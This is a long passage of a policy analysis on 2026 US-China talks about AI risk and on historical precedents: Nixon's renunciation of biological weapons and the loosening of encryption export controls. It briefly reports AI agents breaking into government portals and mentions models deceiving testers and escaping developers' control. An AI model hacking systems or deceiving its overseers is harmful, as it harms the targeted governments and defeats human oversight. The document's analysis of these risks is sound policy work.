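Because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, the dialogue might not cover the systems that campaigners want to ban. Neither government said what would count as an incident or what each would have to tell the other. On the day of the November meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that officials had yet to settle the channel's details.

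Even a vague arrangement could be useful. Veja mentions that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government portal and several American government sites. If agents from an American company did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had ordered the attack, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same explanation, so the channel will work only if the caller can offer evidence, such as the agents' logs, which companies and security agencies may not want to share.

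### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, four days after the fact sheet, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

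The accord covers only part of what Amodei had asked for that month. An external auditor does some of the work he wanted embedded evaluators to do, but the accord contains nothing on the pace of development. The auditor can find that a company has broken its own safety rules, but has no grounds for objecting to a larger model unless those rules already restrict training.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who pushed Anthropic out; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance and Bessent are also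 members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

The Force has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should play. It will also review how federal agencies learn of AI-related hacks, jailbreaks and other failures. That review matters for the channel with Beijing, because Washington can only warn China about incidents it knows of. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting the Force as a conventional regulator. Until the Force reports, Clayton's remarks on his appointment are the best guide to its approach.

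He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the United States deal with the other risks. Being first does help with some dangers. For example, the country with the best model for finding software vulnerabilities can repair its own systems before others attack them. It helps much less with losing control of an AI system, since the first country to build a system that nobody can control is the first to face the consequences. A spy chief is well placed to judge China's progress but has less reason to know whether an American company can control its next model. The government's experts on that question work at CAISSI, the testing center that officials had told to stop publishing its assessments.

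### What Bessent wanted from the dialogue

Bessent explained the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue carried no commitment to slow AI development.

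The exchange on testing could do more for a future halt if it included test results as well as best practices. Governments that disagree about how likely a catastrophe is will struggle to agree on a joint halt, and shared evidence of the danger could bring their estimates closer together. Best practices don't provide that evidence, because Chinese officials could learn exactly how American laboratories test for deception without learning how often American models deceive. Results would be more persuasive, but they would also reveal what each side's models can do.

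Since the spring, Bessent had said that American strength made the talks possible. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he said in May that he did not think they would be taking place if China were ahead, and that the United States would write its own practices and values into AI safety and "roll those out to the world". In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). The country in the lead is in a good position to offer talks, but it also has the most to lose from a limit that lets others catch up. If Washington will talk only while it is ahead, it will be asking Beijing to accept limits while China is behind.

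### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November for about an hour in Shenzhen, at the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. That day a new American rule began requiring licenses to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. The rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from using the chips in foreign data centers. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's account of the meeting did not mention chips.

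The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human control of military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in three ways that differ in scope. The broadest was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, which could rule out a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself. The second ruled out autonomy for "major military actions". The narrowest was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could satisfy that version by approving the start of a bombing campaign and letting a machine choose every target.

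In China's version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from Xinhua, Xi told Trump that they should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control. This is wider than Bessent's account because it covers civilian AI and could include a system that escapes its developers. It is also vaguer because it contains no military commitments. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account did include a promise of more cooperation on AI.

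| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| **Dialogue** | On the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" | On the risks and benefits of AI |
| **Testing practice** | Bessent expected an exchange | Not in Xinhua's September announcement |
| **Human control** | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI in general to remain under human control |
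| **Limit on development** | None | None |

No written statement after the talks included the military understanding, VOA reports. On the same day, however, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

President Biden and Xi had set a written precedent in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The 2024 understanding was easier to define, because it covered one decision that very few people can make. It was also easy to accept, since neither government wanted a machine to launch its missiles. Bessent's version would extend to conventional warfare, where armies have a strong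 incentive to automate. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than an opponent. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

American military policy was moving the same way. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. The plan is compatible with the narrowest version of the understanding but hard to reconcile with the broadest. Anthropic had lost its Pentagon business partly because it refused to let Claude run weapons that attack without a human decision, and Bessent's broadest wording would mean that Trump had accepted an even stricter rule.

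Neither country could easily check whether the other was complying. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn the first into the second. Very large training runs are easier to detect, so a limit on them might have been easier to verify, but the agreement the leaders reportedly reached in Shenzhen didn't include one.

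### How far Trump moved

Trump began the autumn opposed to AI guardrails. In September, Axios reported, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the Shenzhen summit he called AI "almost completely good", said it had "some bad elements" that needed watching, and opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

After the meeting he sounded more open to guardrails. Frudd quotes him telling Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". On 20 November he told reporters that the two countries would adopt some "joint guardrails", then added, "whoever wins SI wins". He also warned against ending up in a "deep second position" behind China.

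His description of Beijing changed along with his own position. In September he said that China, like him, wanted to leave AI where it was, and by November he said that both wanted moderate regulation. Claiming that China shares his view makes a joint rule easier to present at home as a deal between equals. But he was willing to accept only rules that required little sacrifice, and a halt would require a great deal. If he believes that second place is ruinous, he can welcome a warning system because it would not reduce the American lead, and reject a six-month pause because it would.

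### What the new Congress can do

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes Republican losses in the November midterm elections. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, has already called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and told her colleagues that this "can't wait until 2027".

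Republican losses make such a law only slightly easier to pass while Trump opposes it. Under current Senate rules, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, assuming every member voted. They would need votes from many Republicans, including some who see AI mainly as a contest with China.

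Smaller changes are more plausible. The majority party in each chamber chairs its committees, which can summon officials and ask exactly what Trump agreed to in Shenzhen. Congress could also require human control of weapons by law. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on military AI in June, one of them on human responsibility for defense systems, but the outgoing Congress has not passed either. Any bill not enacted by January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

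If Trump changed his mind, he could promise Xi a limit on training without asking the Senate to approve a treaty. But no existing law clearly lets him impose that limit on American companies, so Chinese officials would have reason to discount his promise until Congress clearly gave him that power.

### A first step or a safer race

Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, advised readers in the title of an assessment not to count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI, but not to count them out either (Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026)). The results are consistent with both parts of that advice.

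The hopeful argument is that rivals usually learn to exchange warnings before they limit what they build. Berkowitz reports that some observers likened the incident channel to the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Moscow signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August and their first agreement to limit strategic missiles in 1972. Officials who have handled a few incidents together know whom to call and which claims have turned out to be true. A joint halt needs that kind of trust, and in 2026 Washington and Beijing had little of it on AI.

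The same history also supports the skeptics. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew several times over between the hotline and the 1972 agreement, so communication reduced the risk of accidental war but did not slow the arms race. Bessent described the AI talks in similar terms on 20 November, saying that human control of military operations had "nothing to do with competition" and that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier".

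Risk management could even weaken the case for a halt. In the earlier game, if racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, a state that races alone can expect a payoff of 2.8, less than the 3 it gets from a joint halt. If the talks cut that risk to 20%, the expected payoff from racing alone rises to 3.2, and the reason to halt disappears. That would be a fair result if the danger had really fallen. But an incident channel and a rule about weapons mostly reduce the risk of accidental war, and do much less about a model that its developers cannot control. Leaders who felt safer because of these measures might race when they should not.

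On the evidence so far, the skeptics describe the agreements more accurately. Washington tightened its chip controls on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and neither government offered the other anything in exchange for slowing down. The hopeful view would become more convincing if the next agreement concerned training. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, without limiting how many they could launch. A similar agreement to give notice of very large training runs would slow nobody down, but it would give both governments practice in declaring what they were building and checking what the other had declared. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

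## The 1969 American renunciation of biological weapons

In 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing offered to limit its AI development before the other did. President Richard Nixon took a comparable unilateral step with biological weapons on 25 November 1969, when he announced that the United States would not use them, would dispose of its stocks and would do only defensive research. The Soviet Union had promised nothing in return. The State Department has since published much of the secret record of the decision in its series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. In these papers, security officials themselves argue that the country did not need the weapon.

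### The program and its critics

The American program dated from the Second World War. The Army developed the weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland and produced them at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas from late 1954. During the 1950s it tested a cluster bomb that held 536 small anthrax bombs and was intended for use against Soviet cities.

By 1969 the program was small. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's report for Nixon, put the program's cost at $36.4 million a year, or roughly $320 million in 2026 money. Research, development and testing took up $29.4 million of this. The armed forces had eight aircraft spray tanks for biological agents and no missiles ready to deliver them. The agents decayed, so the Army had to keep making more. National Security Council (NSC) staff gave the example of wheat rust, a crop-destroying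 fungus that cost $800,000 a year to replenish.

Most of the public anger was about chemical weapons. In March 1968 nerve gas drifted out of an Army test site in Utah and about 6,000 sheep died. In July 1969 a leak of nerve gas on Okinawa sent more than 20 Americans to the hospital. The military was also using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which many governments thought illegal. Tucker (2002), in *A Farewell to Germs*, stresses the television reports of early 1969, from which many Americans first learned of these programs. Congress then passed a law restricting the testing and transport of chemical and biological weapons. The law took effect six days before Nixon's announcement. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) records further restrictions in October 1970.

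These pressures explain why the government reviewed its policy, but not why it gave up biological weapons and kept the chemical ones that had caused most of the trouble.

### Who took part in the review

Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, asked for a review. On 30 April 1969 he wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that he was increasingly worried about the two programs and how they looked to the public. A month later, in *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, Kissinger (1969) ordered the agencies to examine the threat, the possible uses of the weapons, the aims of research and the American position on arms control. He wanted an answer by 5 September. The Defense Department was late with its part, and the agencies finished their report on 10 November.

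Kissinger chaired a 90-minute meeting about a draft on 30 October. The minutes, in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), list officials from the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the White House science office, among others. The armed services therefore had to defend the weapon in front of people who had no stake in it. For biological weapons, the NSC staff had prepared four options:

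- keep a full capability, including lethal agents;
- keep only agents meant to make people ill for a time;
- do research for both attack and defense;
- do research for defense only.

Laird's office recommended research for defense only. Laird had also told his staff to stop using the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped two separate programs together, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Once officials discussed the programs separately, they could give up biological weapons without weakening the case for chemical ones.

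The State Department agreed with Laird about biological weapons. Its ambassador to the United Nations, Charles Yost, also hoped Nixon would seek ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The United States had signed the protocol but never ratified it. A panel of the president's science advisers also favored ending offensive biological work.

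Only the Joint Chiefs disagreed with Laird's office. The NSC staff's summary stated that all other agencies agreed with it, and someone added "except JCS" by hand. The interdepartmental report makes a reasonable case for the Joint Chiefs' position. Having the weapons might deter others from using them, and keeping them cost very little. If the United States closed its production plant and then changed its mind, it would need two or three years to make useful quantities again.

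Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, had the most influence of anyone outside the government. He had worked at the arms control agency in the summer of 1963 and had campaigned against the weapons since. According to The Nation, he advised Nixon through Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague. Michael Guhin, who worked on the review for the NSC, recalled in Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018) that Meselson could explain very complicated issues in words anyone could understand.

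The full National Security Council met on 18 November. A draft of the president's decision, the council's *National Security Decision Memorandum* (1969), had been ready the day before and already limited the United States to defensive research. Meselson later told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Nixon had little hesitation once the matter reached him.

### Why biological weapons seemed useless

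Officials doubted that retaliating with biological weapons would be useful. A biological attack might look like a natural epidemic, so the government would first have to discover that it had been attacked and by whom. It would then have to prepare its own attack and wait days for the enemy to fall ill. By that time, an enemy that had planned for biological war would have its defenses ready. Against a large Soviet attack, the United States would use nuclear weapons anyway. The NSC staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility", and that incapacitating ones might help only against a poor country with no defenses and no way to escalate.

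Nixon's speechwriter William Safire asked him whether the country should keep a few biological weapons as a deterrent. Nixon put the point more bluntly, answering that if anyone used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em".

The same officials reached a different conclusion about chemical weapons:

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Annual cost** | $36.4 million | $172 million, including tear gas and herbicides |
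| **American stocks** | No large inventory of dry agents | About 30,000 tons of lethal agents |
| **Intelligence on the Soviet program** | Very limited | Extensive but incomplete |
| **Value in retaliation** | Doubtful, because effects are slow and hard to confine | Would make enemy troops wear cumbersome protective clothing too |
| **Nixon's decision** | No use at all; defensive research only | No first use; keep weapons for retaliation |

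Nixon's decision, set out in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), kept a chemical capability for retaliation, although the National Security Archive, a private research institute, describes him as ending all offensive chemical programs too. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union planned to put chemical warheads on about a third of its ground-launched tactical missiles and rockets in a general nuclear war. Officials kept the weapon for which they saw a documented threat and a battlefield use.

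### Why giving them up could make the country safer

Meselson and other critics argued that biological weapons were useless to the United States and could even harm it, because American research could make them easier for others to obtain. Nuclear weapons were so expensive that only a few countries had them. If American scientists perfected a cheap way to kill millions of people, poorer countries could copy it, and the United States would lose much of the advantage that its wealth and nuclear arsenal gave it.

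The interdepartmental report supports the premise of this argument. It states that any country with even a limited modern industrial base could acquire a crude capability, that much of the technology was public, and that drug factories could be adapted to make the agents. But it did not list the spread of the weapons among its arguments against keeping a lethal capability, which were that the effects were hard to control, that the weapons were not needed as a deterrent, and that they limited arms control. The proliferation argument may have mattered more to Meselson and the science advisers than to the agencies.

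Suppose a biological attack on the United States would do 1,000 units of harm, and American development work raises the chance of such an attack by one percentage point. The work then adds 10 units of expected harm, so the weapons are worth having only if they provide more than 10 units of security. If nuclear weapons already provide nearly all the deterrence that biological weapons could, biological weapons will not add that much. A government that reasons this way can give up a weapon without trusting its rivals.

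The weapons may not have been as useless as officials claimed. Tucker argued in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology) that secret American field trials had shown how many people they could kill, and that Nixon may have been trying to mislead poorer countries into thinking biological weapons were not worth the effort. A footnote in the interdepartmental report also cites test results suggesting that commanders could control the effects in attacks smaller than a strategic one. Nixon warned in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) that the weapons might "produce global epidemics", but the main American agents, such as anthrax and tularemia, do not spread easily from person to person.

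Tucker's objection does not undermine the decision, because a more effective weapon would be more dangerous in other hands, and the United States would still have had nuclear weapons. But the objection does show that the judgment that biological weapons had little use depended on having nuclear ones. A country without nuclear weapons could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same field trials.

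Nixon also had political reasons. He could answer some of the criticism over Vietnam by giving up a weapon that few commanders wanted, while keeping the tear gas and herbicides that the military was using there.

### Toxins and the destruction of the stocks

The decision left open whether the renunciation covered toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms, such as the bacterial poison that causes botulism. Toxins don't multiply or infect anyone, so the Army could argue that they were chemical weapons. But producing toxins in quantity meant growing bacteria at a plant like Pine Bluff, and foreigners could hardly have told such a plant from a germ weapons factory.

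Meselson sent Kissinger a memo about the omission, quoting a Washington Post editorial that asked how a president could renounce typhoid and embrace botulism. On 14 February 1970 Nixon extended the renunciation to all toxins, including any that chemists might synthesize. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* gives Meselson sole credit, which is probably too generous, since members of Congress had also objected to the omission. Meselson (1970) wrote to Nixon the next day that future generations might see the decision as "a crucial choice in the life of our species".

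Guhin writes in *Request for Defense's Recommendations re Destruction of Biological Weapons* that the agencies agreed on a plan to destroy the stocks. The Army carried it out between 1971 and 1973. The government also gave the people who ran the program other work. Part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research center, though defensive work continued there, and the Pine Bluff plant became a federal laboratory that studies toxic substances.

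Compliance was nearly complete, but in 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, despite Nixon's order. The amount had no military importance, but the discovery showed that a president could not be certain what his own agencies had destroyed, and foreign governments had much less information than he did.

### The 1972 convention and the Soviet violation

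Nixon's decision made it easier for the United States to support a treaty that Britain had proposed in July 1969. The British draft banned the production and possession of biological weapons but did not provide for on-site inspections. In the interdepartmental report, officials listed this as a drawback and warned that the United States could not detect violations on its own. They also pointed out that if the country had already limited itself to research, the treaty would not make it less secure.

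The Soviet Union at first wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons. In 1971 it accepted one on biological weapons and toxins alone, and countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The State Department notes that the Senate did not approve the convention or the Geneva Protocol during Nixon's first term. The United States ratified both in 1975.

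The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian drug and vaccine institutes, to work alongside its military laboratories. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, who helped run the network, describes a workforce of tens of thousands and weapons based on anthrax, plague and smallpox. He writes that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon had ended the American program, and thought the United States had only hidden it better. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, suggested in 2000 that American counterintelligence had helped create this belief by passing Moscow false reports of continuing work through double agents.

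Nixon had promised that American intelligence would watch foreign programs closely to prevent surprise, but it took many years to learn how large the Soviet program was. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson at first found that explanation plausible. He could not lead a team to the city until 1992, when the team traced the deaths to a plume of anthrax from the plant. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, had defected to Britain and described the network. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, also admitted to the program in 1992.

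This history is strong evidence against expecting a rival to follow a good example. Nixon had said he hoped his example would contribute to an atmosphere of peace, but Soviet leaders responded by building one of the largest biological weapons programs ever. The convention made that program illegal but gave other countries no practical way to expose it.

### Whether the United States was less safe

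Defenders of Nixon's decision can accept all of this and still argue that the United States lost very little. The Soviet program was dangerous, especially because smallpox could have escaped from a laboratory. But American germ weapons would not have helped to prevent a leak, give warning of an attack or vaccinate people. American nuclear weapons still gave Soviet leaders the same reason not to attack.

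In the game of halting and racing, a state that halts alone gets 0. The payoffs for biological weapons were probably different. Suppose the United States gets 3 if both sides give them up, 2.5 if it gives them up alone, 2.8 if it alone keeps them, and 2 if both keep them. The 2.5 reflects continued nuclear deterrence, and the 2.8 is below 3 because others learn from the American program how to make the weapons. With these payoffs, the United States does better by giving them up whatever the Soviet Union does. Verification would still help expose the Soviet program, but the decision does not depend on it.

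The renunciation had drawbacks. Officials had warned that a purely defensive program would lose expertise and raise the risk of technological surprise. The Biological Weapons Convention may also have encouraged some people to think the problem was solved. A president could have given up the weapons and still spent more on vaccines, detection and intelligence, so these drawbacks are better arguments for stronger defenses than for keeping an arsenal.

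It is harder to establish whether the renunciation slowed the spread of biological weapons. Iraq signed the convention in 1972 and built the weapons in the 1980s. Perhaps more countries would have built them if the United States had kept advertising their value, but nobody can measure that.

### Comparing biological weapons with frontier AI

The biggest difference is that the United States had a substitute for biological weapons in its nuclear arsenal. Nuclear weapons would also deter a Chinese attack on American territory whichever country had the better AI, at least until AI could disable them. But they cannot find flaws in software or analyze intelligence, and a threat to use them over ordinary hacking would not be credible. The closest substitute for the next AI model is the current one, which would stay in service during a halt but would not relieve the fear that China will build something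 much better. If that fear is justified, a unilateral halt could be worth 0, whereas the United States lost almost nothing by giving up biological weapons unilaterally.

AI is also far more useful to the military than biological weapons were. In 1969 the armed forces had eight spray tanks and no urgent plans to use them. By 2026 they had used Claude in a war and put several companies' models on classified networks. In this, AI is more like the chemical weapons that Nixon kept. Officials treated the unpredictable effects of biological weapons as a military defect as well as a moral objection, and the same reasoning could apply to a model that might not obey its operators. But they were describing weapons that the Army had tested for years, while the strongest fears about AI concern systems that nobody has built. A Pentagon official can find today's models useful without having any evidence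 about whether the next one will be controllable.

A stock of anthrax has no commercial value, so Nixon faced no opposition from companies that wanted to sell it. OpenAI alone had annualized revenue in 2025 of over 60 times the annual cost of the whole biological weapons program, adjusted for inflation. The convention also bans only weapons and allows research, vaccines and medicines. At a scientific meeting in 2000, Meselson said that electronics, aviation and nuclear energy had all been used for hostile purposes, but he was cautiously optimistic that biotechnology could avoid this, Castillo reported in the Harvard Crimson. A comparable rule for AI would ban particular military or criminal uses and let training continue. A halt would stop development of the general technology, including the versions that companies want to sell to hospitals and banks.

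The number of actors can be an argument for restraint or against it. Nixon's advisers worried that dozens of countries could afford biological weapons, so the United States had good reason not to show them how to make them. Only a few companies in the United States and China can afford to train the most capable AI models. That makes a joint halt easier to organize, but the United States has more to lose by halting alone because it has an advantage in computing power that it did not have in growing bacteria.

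The argument about teaching others still applies to some extent. Chinese developers learn from American models and release many of their own for anyone to download, including criminals and governments that could never have afforded to train one. If American developers advanced more slowly, advanced capabilities would probably spread more slowly too. But the main beneficiary of American work is a rival that can continue on its own, whereas Nixon's advisers worried about countries that might never develop biological weapons without help.

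A halt to AI development has one advantage over a ban on biological weapons, which is that violations would be harder to hide. A factory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and Biopreparat hid a huge program behind civilian institutes. Training a frontier model takes a data center large enough for satellites to see, so even imperfect inspections would have more to check than they would if they were looking for a few fermenters. A treaty on AI training could therefore be verified better than the 1972 convention, and it would need to be. Nixon could risk being wrong about Moscow because biological weapons added so little to Soviet power. A president who halted American AI development without inspections could safely make the same mistake about China only if falling behind it in AI mattered as little.

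## Encryption, satellites and GPS as technologies that left security control

Nixon gave up a weapon by ordering the Army to destroy it. A government can also give up control of a technology by allowing companies to sell it. Between 1996 and 2014, the United States did this with strong encryption, accurate GPS and most commercial satellites. These examples of desecuritization matter to the argument for halting frontier AI because the technologies spread faster afterward.

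### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War, nearly all its users were armies and governments, and American law listed it as a munition. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) gives a detailed history of how that changed. Neither writer was neutral, since Whitfield Diffie helped to invent public-key cryptography, which now protects commerce on the internet, and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules.

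A company exporting a munition needed a State Department license for each product and customer. On cryptography the department relied on the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications. A license could take months, and the exporter had to name the final buyer, which a company selling through dealers often couldn't do. Goods with both civilian and military uses came under the Commerce Department instead. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had requested, compares the two systems:

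| | Munitions (State Department) | Dual-use goods (Commerce Department) |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounds for refusal** | General, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a banned country |
| **Deadline for a decision** | None | 120 days |
| **Similar products sold abroad** | Officials may ignore them | Officials must consider them |
| **Appeal to a judge** | No | Yes |
| **Periodic review of what is on the list** | No | Yes |

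The council's panel concluded that the controls served to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government inspect commercial products and influence their design. Senior intelligence officials already accepted that they would intercept less in the long run, so they were trying to gain time.

The NSA lost its near-monopoly on cryptography in the 1970s, when IBM and several academics began publishing work on it. The National Research Council recounts that an NSA employee warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The researchers gave the talk anyway, after Stanford consulted its lawyers. The agency also hoped that an academic committee would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the NSA their papers.

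The export rules weakened encryption inside the United States too, although no law restricted it there. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, according to Diffie and Landau. Building a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive and made it clear to foreign customers that they were getting the inferior product, so most companies sold the weak version to everybody.

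### The Clipper chip

Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. In 1992 the NSA agreed to easier exports for products with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer could break in about a month. The same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years to break a 56-bit key. Even 40-bit keys caused trouble for the NSA if enough people used them, because its equipment had a fraction of a second to identify messages worth recording and could not do so without reading them.

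In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which was meant to provide strong encryption while preserving government access to communications. The chip would use 80-bit keys, and federal agencies would keep a copy of each chip's key, split into two parts. Police or intelligence officers with legal authority could obtain both parts and listen in. The government adopted the system as a voluntary standard in 1994, but hardly anyone bought it. Foreign customers had little reason to want a telephone whose keys were held by the U.S. government. Criminals could avoid the system by using another product, or by encrypting a message before the chip did.

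Clipper also changed the argument inside the government. Most American interception is aimed at other countries, many of them friendly. Officials could hardly admit this in public, so they talked about terrorists, drug dealers and pedophiles instead. Diffie and Landau argue that once officials had justified access as a police matter, their proposals increasingly provided what police needed, such as court orders against individual suspects. Intelligence agencies wanted to sift communications secretly and in bulk. As the proposals offered them less, they put less effort into defending the controls.

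### The 1996 report and the move to Commerce

The National Research Council's report, published in the summer of 1996, concluded that "on balance, the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages". Critics of the controls had expected the panel to support the administration, because 13 of its 16 members had received security clearances and many were former officials. The panel wanted the government to relax export controls gradually, starting with 56-bit products, but not to abolish them.

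The National Research Council panel based much of its case on security. Encryption could protect banks, the power grid and air traffic control from foreign attack, and trade secrets from foreign spies. The panel also warned that strict controls could drive customers to foreign suppliers. The NSA would then know less about the products in use around the world, and Washington would lose its influence over them. Keeping some controls for a while would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies, which the panel thought should give high priority to developing other methods.

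President Clinton transferred commercial encryption to the Commerce Department on 15 November 1996. His memorandum in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* cited the spread of encryption for legitimate private use and the market's value to the American economy. But in the papers accompanying *Executive Order 13026*, Clinton (1996) directed that encryption return to the munitions list if Commerce could not maintain adequate controls under a new export law. The order also let the commerce secretary refuse a license even if foreign companies sold comparable products (White House, 1996), so encryption moved to Commerce without one of the main advantages in the table above. The licensing staff also moved from the State Department to Commerce.

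For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that let the government recover keys. The 1996 panel had expected 56 bits to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, but in July 1998 EFF, the digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Two months later the government dropped the condition, though by then customers around the world wanted 128 bits.

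### Bernstein and the rules of 2000

Software was especially hard to control because people could print its code. The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote an email encryption program, PGP, with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and a federal grand jury investigated him for more than a year. MIT Press then published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could scan. The government did not try to stop the book, but it maintained that the same code in electronic form needed an export license.

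Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged that distinction in court. He wanted to publish an encryption program online and argued that the First Amendment entitled him to do so without a license. A district judge agreed, and so did two of three Ninth Circuit judges in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (May 1999). They held that the rules were a "prepublication licensing scheme" without the safeguards the Constitution requires. Judge Myron Bright joined the majority because source code lets programmers communicate with one another, but he saw merit in the dissent, according to Internet Library, a digest of court decisions.

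The ruling never became binding. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it that autumn so a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge. Bernstein objected that the new rules were still too burdensome, and the litigation continued until 2003, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records. Also in April 2000, the Sixth Circuit ruled in a separate case that the First Amendment protects source code.

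The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed American companies to sell encryption of any strength to private customers abroad, and widely available retail products to foreign governments as well. The government first had about 30 days to review each product. Programmers who published source code freely had only to notify officials. Foreigners working for American computer companies in the United States no longer needed a license to work on encryption, according to the Bureau's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). The 2026 order against Anthropic briefly imposed a similar license requirement on the company's foreign staff.

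### What moved the security agencies

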